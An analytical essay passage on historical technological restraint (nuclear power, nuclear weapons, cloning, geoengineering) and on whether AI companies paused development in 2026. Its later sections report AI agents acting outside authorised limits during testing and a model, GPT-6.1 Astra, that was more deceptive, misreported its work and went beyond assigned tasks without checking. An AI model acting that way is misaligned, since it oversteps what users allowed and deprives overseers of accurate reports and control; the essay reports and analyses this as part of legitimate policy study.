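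### Giving up nuclear power

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Nuclear power is one of its best-documented cases, and several countries responded to it very differently.

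Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident that year, and shut the last of them in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that the country has built almost none since, but leaves open whether campaigners intended this result or whether it came from badly designed regulation.

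The study also estimates what Americans gave up. Under different rules, nuclear electricity might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so switching a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year.

That is a lot of money, but only about 4% of the country's total spending on electricity. The case therefore fits the substitutes rule quite well, since coal did the same job for nearly the same price. It fits less well if we count the roughly 20,000 early deaths a year that AI Impacts thinks the switch from coal would prevent. But a power company doesn't earn anything from cleaner air, so it has little incentive to prevent those deaths.

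The rule also correctly predicts that countries will reconsider when substitutes run short. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. In 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up nearly a fifth of the world's oil shipments. In *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, Heinberg (2026) describes world leaders as suddenly desperate for alternatives, although he thinks small reactors are a bad one. Competition over AI may be adding to the pressure. In May 2025, the White House ordered a reform of the US nuclear regulator. Guerra and Khlaaf, who criticize the order, say officials justified it by citing an alleged AI arms race.

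But restraint can also make a technology less attractive over time. Builders usually get better with practice, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that limits on nuclear construction interrupted this process. Suppose each doubling of total capacity cuts the cost of a plant by 10%. A plant would cost 73% of the original price after three doublings and 43% after eight. If a country bans construction after three, nuclear power stays expensive while solar panels keep getting cheaper, and nuclear power may never catch up. In that case, the ban has helped a different technology win, rather than just delaying the adoption of nuclear power.

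### Who built the bomb and who didn't

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test than nuclear power, because the weapons have no substitute. Many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, draws nearly the opposite lesson in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have the weapons today. Many others could presumably have built them but have held back for decades.

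Both are right about different questions. Someone built the bomb almost as soon as it became feasible, but most countries with the means and a reason to build one have not. The last step of the argument for inevitable AI agents needs only one builder, so the history of the bomb supports that step. The forecast that no nation can realistically stay out of full automation is more like the claim that every country with the means and a reason would build the bomb, which the record contradicts.

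The countries that did build nuclear weapons also rejected some kinds of them. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon with about 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Maas also lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based defences among the systems the United States considered and dropped, partly because of risks and treaties. States competing to build powerful AI could similarly reject the kinds that are hardest to control.

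### Cloning people and cooling the planet

Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but nobody has verifiably cloned a person, and many countries prohibit it. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparently genuine counterexample, but argue that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. That seems fair, since even a ruthless government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait twenty years or more for the child to grow up, and could hire another physicist in the meantime. So cloning shows that people can hold back for a generation when hardly anyone would profit by going ahead, but it is weak evidence that they would do so under pressure.

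Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, is a harder case for them. A companion study by AI Impacts, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Cutting emissions fast enough would be a far more expensive substitute, and geoengineering would start cooling the Earth within months or years, so neither part of the substitutes rule obviously applies. Yet no country has tried it in the fifty or so years since the idea appeared.

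Until 2006, scientists published only one or two papers on geoengineering a year, because most of them considered the subject improper. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. For decades before that, geoengineering was much like the forty technologies in the earlier example that nobody worked on.

Opponents have also stopped experiments. The British project SPICE stalled in 2011 and ended the next year amid a dispute over patents, according to the references in New Consensus' *Past SAI experiments*. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports that Harvard gave up its project in 2024 after objections from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Governments won't use an untested method, and opponents block the tests partly because nobody has shown that the tests are safe.

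Even so, it isn't clear that any country has given up a large gain. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from carrying out stratospheric aerosol injection on its own, which is at most 1% of the benefit to the world. Some of the restraint may also be ordinary caution. AI Impacts considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, take seriously the possibility that the particles could contribute to a catastrophe.

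The restraint may not last either. Semafor reported in 2024 that several start-ups were apparently running their own tests and that regulators were struggling to keep up. Public funding grew in 2025, led by a £57 million British research fund, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere* by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that campaigns against the technology.

Vaccine trials show another way that societies can hold back from something very valuable. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the world lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives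 by holding back. An ethics board gets blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but gets almost no credit if the trial saves thousands of people. Its members can therefore reject an enormously valuable trial without suffering for it. A government that wanted restraint in AI could give a similar board power over the most dangerous systems, although companies would lobby hard against it.

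Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, and says many need much more analysis. In one of the odder cases, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Some of his explanations are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much farther.

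Even a careful list of technologies that societies have held back from would probably leave some out. Maas points out that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built, while the ones they cancelled are little known. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

### Whether any case could refute the substitutes rule

Drago says that the theory is unfalsifiable. If people build a technology, the theory's supporters can say that the advantage was decisive. If people hold back, the supporters can say that the advantage wasn't decisive, or that the restraint is only a delay. Nobody can measure the advantage of a machine that doesn't exist, so it's easy to decide afterwards that the advantage would have been small.

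Many non-nuclear countries had an alliance with the United States, so a defender of the rule could easily call American protection a substitute for the bomb. That may be true. But if an alliance can replace a weapon that supposedly has no substitute, it's hard to think of anything that couldn't count as a substitute.

Supporters of the rule could make it testable by specifying its conditions in advance. They might say that someone will always build a technology within thirty years if it would raise a country's income by 5% within five years and nothing else could achieve half as much. A single failure would then refute the rule. None of the cases above would clearly do so, because nuclear power had substitutes, cloning was too slow, and geoengineering offered each country only a small share of the gain. But very few technologies have met such conditions, so the rule has hardly been tested.

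The French mathematician Laplace proposed, as a rule of thumb, that if something has happened in all n past trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Suppose that three technologies have met the conditions and that people built all three. The chance that people will build the next one is then 4/5, or 80%. Ten out of ten would give only 92%. These numbers are rough because the method treats very different technologies as repeated trials of the same thing, but a perfect record over a few cases doesn't justify the word "inevitable".

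Restraint may depend as much on whether inspectors can find a technology as on whether it has a substitute, which could also explain the bans that Barnett and colleagues cite. Catholic monarchs couldn't control the printing press, Britain couldn't stop smugglers from taking the designs of its industrial machines abroad, and in the 1990s the US government gave up its attempt to restrict strong encryption within about five years. All three technologies were very useful, but they were also easy to copy or hide, unlike a nuclear reactor or a fleet of aircraft spraying particles. The cases don't show whether ease of detection or the availability of substitutes matters more. AI could be easy or hard to restrict, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre but the finished model can be copied onto a few disks.

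If the substitutes rule is correct, though, it counts against the inevitability of highly coherent agents. A somewhat inconsistent agent is a close substitute for a perfectly consistent one if it can do the same work at nearly the same cost, and the evidence so far suggests that it often can. Under the rule, a ban on the most coherent agents should therefore be fairly easy to maintain, but a ban on all capable AI would be much harder.

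People can also create substitutes, as Drago illustrates with renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years while they were uncompetitive, and as production grew they became cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels. He wants people to do the same for AI that assists workers and for powerful systems with narrow uses. He co-founded a company that builds AI to assist workers, so he too gains if readers agree, and he admits he can't guarantee that such AI will keep up with full automation. But if restraint works when there is a good substitute, investing in one can make restraint possible.

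### How a view of history becomes a forecast

The historian Henry Adams noticed in the early 1900s that coal production kept doubling, and he extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses him as an early example of a habit that still shapes arguments about AI. People find a curve in the past, assume it describes history as a whole, and use it to predict the future.

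The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, thinks each technology levels off but new ones keep taking over, so total progress stays exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster, thinks total progress will level off too. He once fitted a curve that levels off to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this are mostly about how history works, and that technical knowledge of AI can't settle them. They say people who think a transformation by AI is certain have a far harder case to make than those who think it merely likely, because they have to be sure that machines can be intelligent, that old trends will continue and that nothing will interrupt them.

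They also warn that believing a technology is inevitable can make it so. Suppose ten companies would each build a risky agent only if they expected a rival to do so. With the same technology and the same profits, none would build it if they all expected restraint, but all would if they read that the agent was inevitable and so expected rivals to build it. An essay arguing that nobody can stop full automation might therefore make it slightly harder to stop.

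A determinist can accept some of this. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that technology largely determines what a society is like, but that people can still affect how it gets there. The essay compares AI to the end of the British Empire. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually, but Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Slowing down can also do harm, and the essay mentions people who will die waiting for self-driving cars, but weighing that harm makes sense only if there is a choice.

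### Ten builders and one barrier

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, questions whether people have an incentive to build dangerous AI at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that people leave most possible machines unbuilt, including countless machines that would only do harm. She argues that an AI that would probably kill everyone, including its makers, would not be profitable to build either, though someone might build it by mistake. She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided, such as genetically modified food and some kinds of medical research, and concludes that doing the same with AI would not be extreme.

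A profitable technology isn't worth building if it will kill the people who build it. But companies and governments disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic of them may go ahead even when all the others think the technology is far too dangerous. This is why so many people say that someone will build it.

If each of ten companies and governments has a 5% chance of building a dangerous agent in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them builds one within ten years is about 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100).

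But their decisions may well be linked. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something, such as an effective treaty, stops all ten for the whole decade. The chance that someone builds the agent is then 0.7 × 99.4%, or 69.6%. Even with a thousand builders, it couldn't exceed 70%. The table shows how much different kinds of restraint would help.

| Situation | Chance that someone builds it within ten years |
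|---|---|
| No shared barrier | 99.4% |
| No shared barrier, but each builder's chance falls to 2.5% a year | 92.0% |
| 30% chance of a barrier that lasts ten years | 69.6% |
| 60% chance of a barrier that lasts ten years | 39.8% |
| 30% chance of a barrier that lasts five years, then fails | 97.3% |

Persuading each builder separately does little to lower the chance that at least one goes ahead. To bring that chance down to 50%, every builder would have to cut its own annual chance from 5% to about 0.7%. So a pause by one AI company, like those of 2026, matters much more if it leads the others to pause too. A barrier that applies to all builders can lower the chance far more, but only if it lasts.

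Controlling the supply of chips is probably the most plausible barrier to frontier AI. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Governments could make both companies report large orders, and then inspect the data centres that receive the chips. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine, so it could be harder for inspectors to recognise than a half-built reactor. The barrier would also have to stop American companies, and the US government has shown little interest in doing that.

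A frightening accident might turn a society against a profitable technology. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima, but the accident led Germany to give up nuclear power. France and China kept theirs, so an accident with AI might stop some developers while others continue. A scientific taboo could spread across borders more easily, as the one on geoengineering did, but it would have been far easier to establish before thousands of researchers had built careers in AI.

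Maas doubts that AI has many of the features that made restraint easier with other technologies. Some technologies that states abandoned needed many years of work before they could produce any benefit, and a single institution often controlled the whole project. AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next, and many of them compete.

Falling costs would weaken any barrier based on chips. Suppose that training a dangerous agent costs $10 billion today and that the cost halves every year as chips and methods improve. The cost would fall to about $310 million after five years and to less than $10 million after ten. By then, thousands of companies could afford it, and inspectors would have to look for something much smaller than a giant data centre. AI Impacts notes that aircraft aren't getting cheaper nearly as quickly as computers, so access to geoengineering should spread more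 slowly.

Copying is a more immediate problem. If Barak is right that turning a trained model into an agent costs little, then limits on chips can't prevent people from making agents out of models they have already downloaded. At best, the limits would hold back more capable models that nobody has trained yet. They might also have to work better than any restriction on nuclear power has. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing half of them removes about half the risk. If a single AI agent could cause a global disaster, stopping nine builders out of ten might not be enough.

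## Have AI companies held back when it cost them?

In 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI agents had good reason to slow down, because agents from several of them had acted outside their authorised limits during testing or training. The companies also had a lot to lose by slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same business customers, and both planned to sell shares to the public. If commercial pressure always overrides a developer's reasons to stop, neither company would have slowed down.

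The companies each paused part of their work, and OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a new model. But the pauses were short, so whether this shows real restraint depends on how much the companies gave up.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved the security of its research systems. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that smaller training runs and tests continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

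OpenAI was also slowing work on Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August it said Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber-security in its Preparedness Framework, its rules on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that rating and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September.

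OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only cost it quantified was monitoring its agents, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. If a project's agents use $50 million of computing power, monitoring them costs about another $10 million, and that cost continues after a pause ends.

Anthropic at first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' mid-August report *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are settings in which a model practises tasks, and the company could presumably keep using the safer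 ones. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI's second pause, after another incident on 20 September, was wider: it stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models now had to train without internet access, which OpenAI said would continue until it had adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

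OpenAI still sold new products during the pause. Its list of releases shows that it launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, two days after the pause began.

Then, on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking with anyone (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Yet the next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price.

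Customers didn't have to wait long for a new Astra either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic expected to list its shares, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers who had expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited 17 to 47 extra days for an upgrade. If a new flagship brought in an additional $10 billion a year, that delay would cost between about $470 million and $1.3 billion, minus whatever customers spent on Sol in the meantime. OpenAI, which was trying to raise funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, could afford even a loss that large.

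The new model was also better at speeding up AI development, which might have justified a longer wait. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for this ability.

### The pressure to carry on

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, in The Next Web, summarises Anthropic's argument that the world ends up less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals race ahead.

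The argument may be right, because less careful companies could set the pace if the most careful one stops. But any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and probably most of them do. If three companies all reason this way, none of them stops, even if all three think development is too fast.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company can pause briefly without a pledge. It paused some training in the summer, after it had dropped its pledge. A pledge matters more when a pause is long and expensive, because the company is then most tempted to find a reason to continue.

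OpenAI's leaders felt the same pressure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was very urgent to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models the week OpenAI launched Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If OpenAI had still been paused that week, its three main rivals would have been improving their products while it waited.

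The US government imposed some of the year's delays, so those don't count as restraint by companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These cases make voluntary delays harder to interpret, because a company that expects the government to delay its model may prefer to delay it first, on its own terms.

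### Why a company might want everyone to slow down

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

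The letter's signatories want governments and companies to be able to slow down together if they decide to, because they think no company or country can do it alone. The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter doesn't call for a pause. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the signatories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, the trap in which the two hostile states both cut their precautions and ended up worse off.

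In an invented example of how companies could fall into the same trap, two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause for three months to fix their agents. Pausing costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales. If only one pauses, it also loses customers worth $3 billion to the other. A company that doesn't pause has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs A and B $20 billion each in lost trust and new restrictions. Each set of unfixed agents therefore costs A and B an expected $2 billion each.

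| | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Only A pauses | −$6 billion | +$1 billion |
| Neither pauses | −$4 billion | −$4 billion |

Two hypothetical AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause development. If B pauses, A gains $1 billion by carrying on and loses $1 billion by pausing. If B carries on, A loses $4 billion by carrying on and $6 billion by pausing. A therefore does better by carrying on in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both carry on, although each would be $3 billion better off if they paused together. Both chief executives could sincerely call for a slowdown and still approve the next training run.

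It is useful to know when a company would pause without an agreement. Let D be the sales it delays by pausing, L the value of the customers it loses to a rival that carries on, and R the expected cost to the company itself of leaving its own agents unfixed. It should pause alone if

D + L < R.

A joint pause doesn't lose either company any customers, and it removes the risk from both sets of agents. So both companies prefer it to no pause if

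D < 2R.

In the example, D is $1 billion and R is $2 billion, so a company would pause alone only if it expected to lose less than $1 billion worth of customers. But each company would accept a joint pause that delayed up to $4 billion of its sales.

The pauses of 2026 may well have met the first condition. Few customers will leave within 11 days because of a pause in training, especially if the company keeps releasing products. L is also small for a company with a long lead, because its customers have no better product to switch to. That may be why Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on having a long lead. A year-long pause would make both D and L far larger, and a company might then want a joint pause but be unwilling to pause first.

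R includes only the company's own losses. A firm stops checking its agents too soon when other people bear part of the harm. For the same reason, even a slowdown that all the companies agree on could be much shorter than the public would want.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He warned that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well.

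*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes the co-founder's plan. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check whether it was following its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

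Anthropic took the first step on its own, which required little sacrifice because using evaluators doesn't require stopping any work. Evaluators could still make a joint slowdown more practical by reporting cheating, as inspectors could in a race between states.

The second step is much harder. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason, so companies might need permission to slow down together.

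OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker form of restraint, because a company that builds an agent and doesn't sell it can still use it for its own research, and could release it whenever competition from a rival compelled it to.

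Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and cited Meta's delay of Muse. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without waiting for an agreement. But a company's own interests might not be enough to make it hold back a model that is dangerous mainly to other people, or one that would take a year to fix.

Governments were less receptive than most of the executives. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The newspaper had some reason to think so, since Amodei also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States.

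Romero also mentions a more cynical reading, that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. A slowdown could also benefit the leading companies more directly, because if everyone slowed down equally, the leaders would keep their lead and could spend less on defending it. So even if Amodei is sincere, his support for a joint slowdown is little evidence of whether he would accept one in which Anthropic lost its position.

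In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for new laws and argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Barnett and colleagues believe nearly the opposite, though Amodei is mostly discussing how to build powerful AI. He thinks "a sizable number of actors" can build it, and he intends Anthropic to remain one of them.

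### Restraint or quality control

AI companies may have made these pauses because they are willing to give up money for safety. Or they may have stopped because an agent nobody can control is a bad product, in which case they would start again once they had fixed it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses will demand control, which would lead AI companies to behave in much the same way.

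GPT-6.1 Astra fits the second reading well. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what work it had done. Customers care about both. If a manager's purchasing agent orders furniture she didn't ask for and then misreports what it bought, she will soon cancel her subscription.

Jain also said the model was less inclined to become lazy when a task got difficult. Mint, in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, describes OpenAI as facing a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing things it wasn't authorised to do. OpenAI's decision not to sell the more persistent agent is evidence against the idea that the market always rewards an agent for pursuing its task harder. But persistence isn't the same as coherence, and none of the published reasons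 for shelving the model concerns whether its preferences fit together.

The pauses in training are better evidence of restraint, because no customer was using those models yet. But a company whose unreleased agent breaks into somebody else's systems may still face lawsuits and investigations, and it gives politicians a reason to regulate. In early September, two US lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which Semafor described as largely symbolic. A company that only wanted to avoid stricter limits might also have paused training for two weeks.

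Since both readings predict most of what happened, the events of 2026 shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that OpenAI is a restrained company or a purely commercial one. A restrained company would shelve a badly controlled model 95% of the time, say, and a commercial one 80% of the time. After seeing OpenAI shelve the model, the reader should put the probability that it is restrained at

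0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

Now suppose the company holds back an agent that works perfectly, has willing customers and is dangerous mainly to outsiders. If a restrained company would do this 50% of the time and a commercial one 5%, then starting from even odds, the probability that the company is restrained rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%.

OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber-security abilities come closest to a company holding back at its own expense. Astra was very good at finding security flaws, and many customers would have paid for that. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced abilities, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. So it knowingly sold a less useful product, largely to protect people who weren't its customers. The main reason to doubt that this was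 voluntary is that the government had already forced restrictions on GPT-5.6, and might well have done the same to Astra.

A longer pause would be stronger evidence of restraint than another short one, because it would be hard to explain as quality control if a company kept its best agent off the market for six months while a rival took its customers. No company did anything like this in 2026. Anthropic might argue that it has made sacrifices for its principles, since Amodei says it has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

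Outsiders could also learn a lot from the standards that companies apply. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can fail them. But a company facing a close deadline can pass its next model by lowering its standards. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests that the original news report didn't name. If outside evaluators could compare all three versions of Astra on those tests, they could tell whether GPT-6.2 had improved enough to pass or OpenAI had become less strict.
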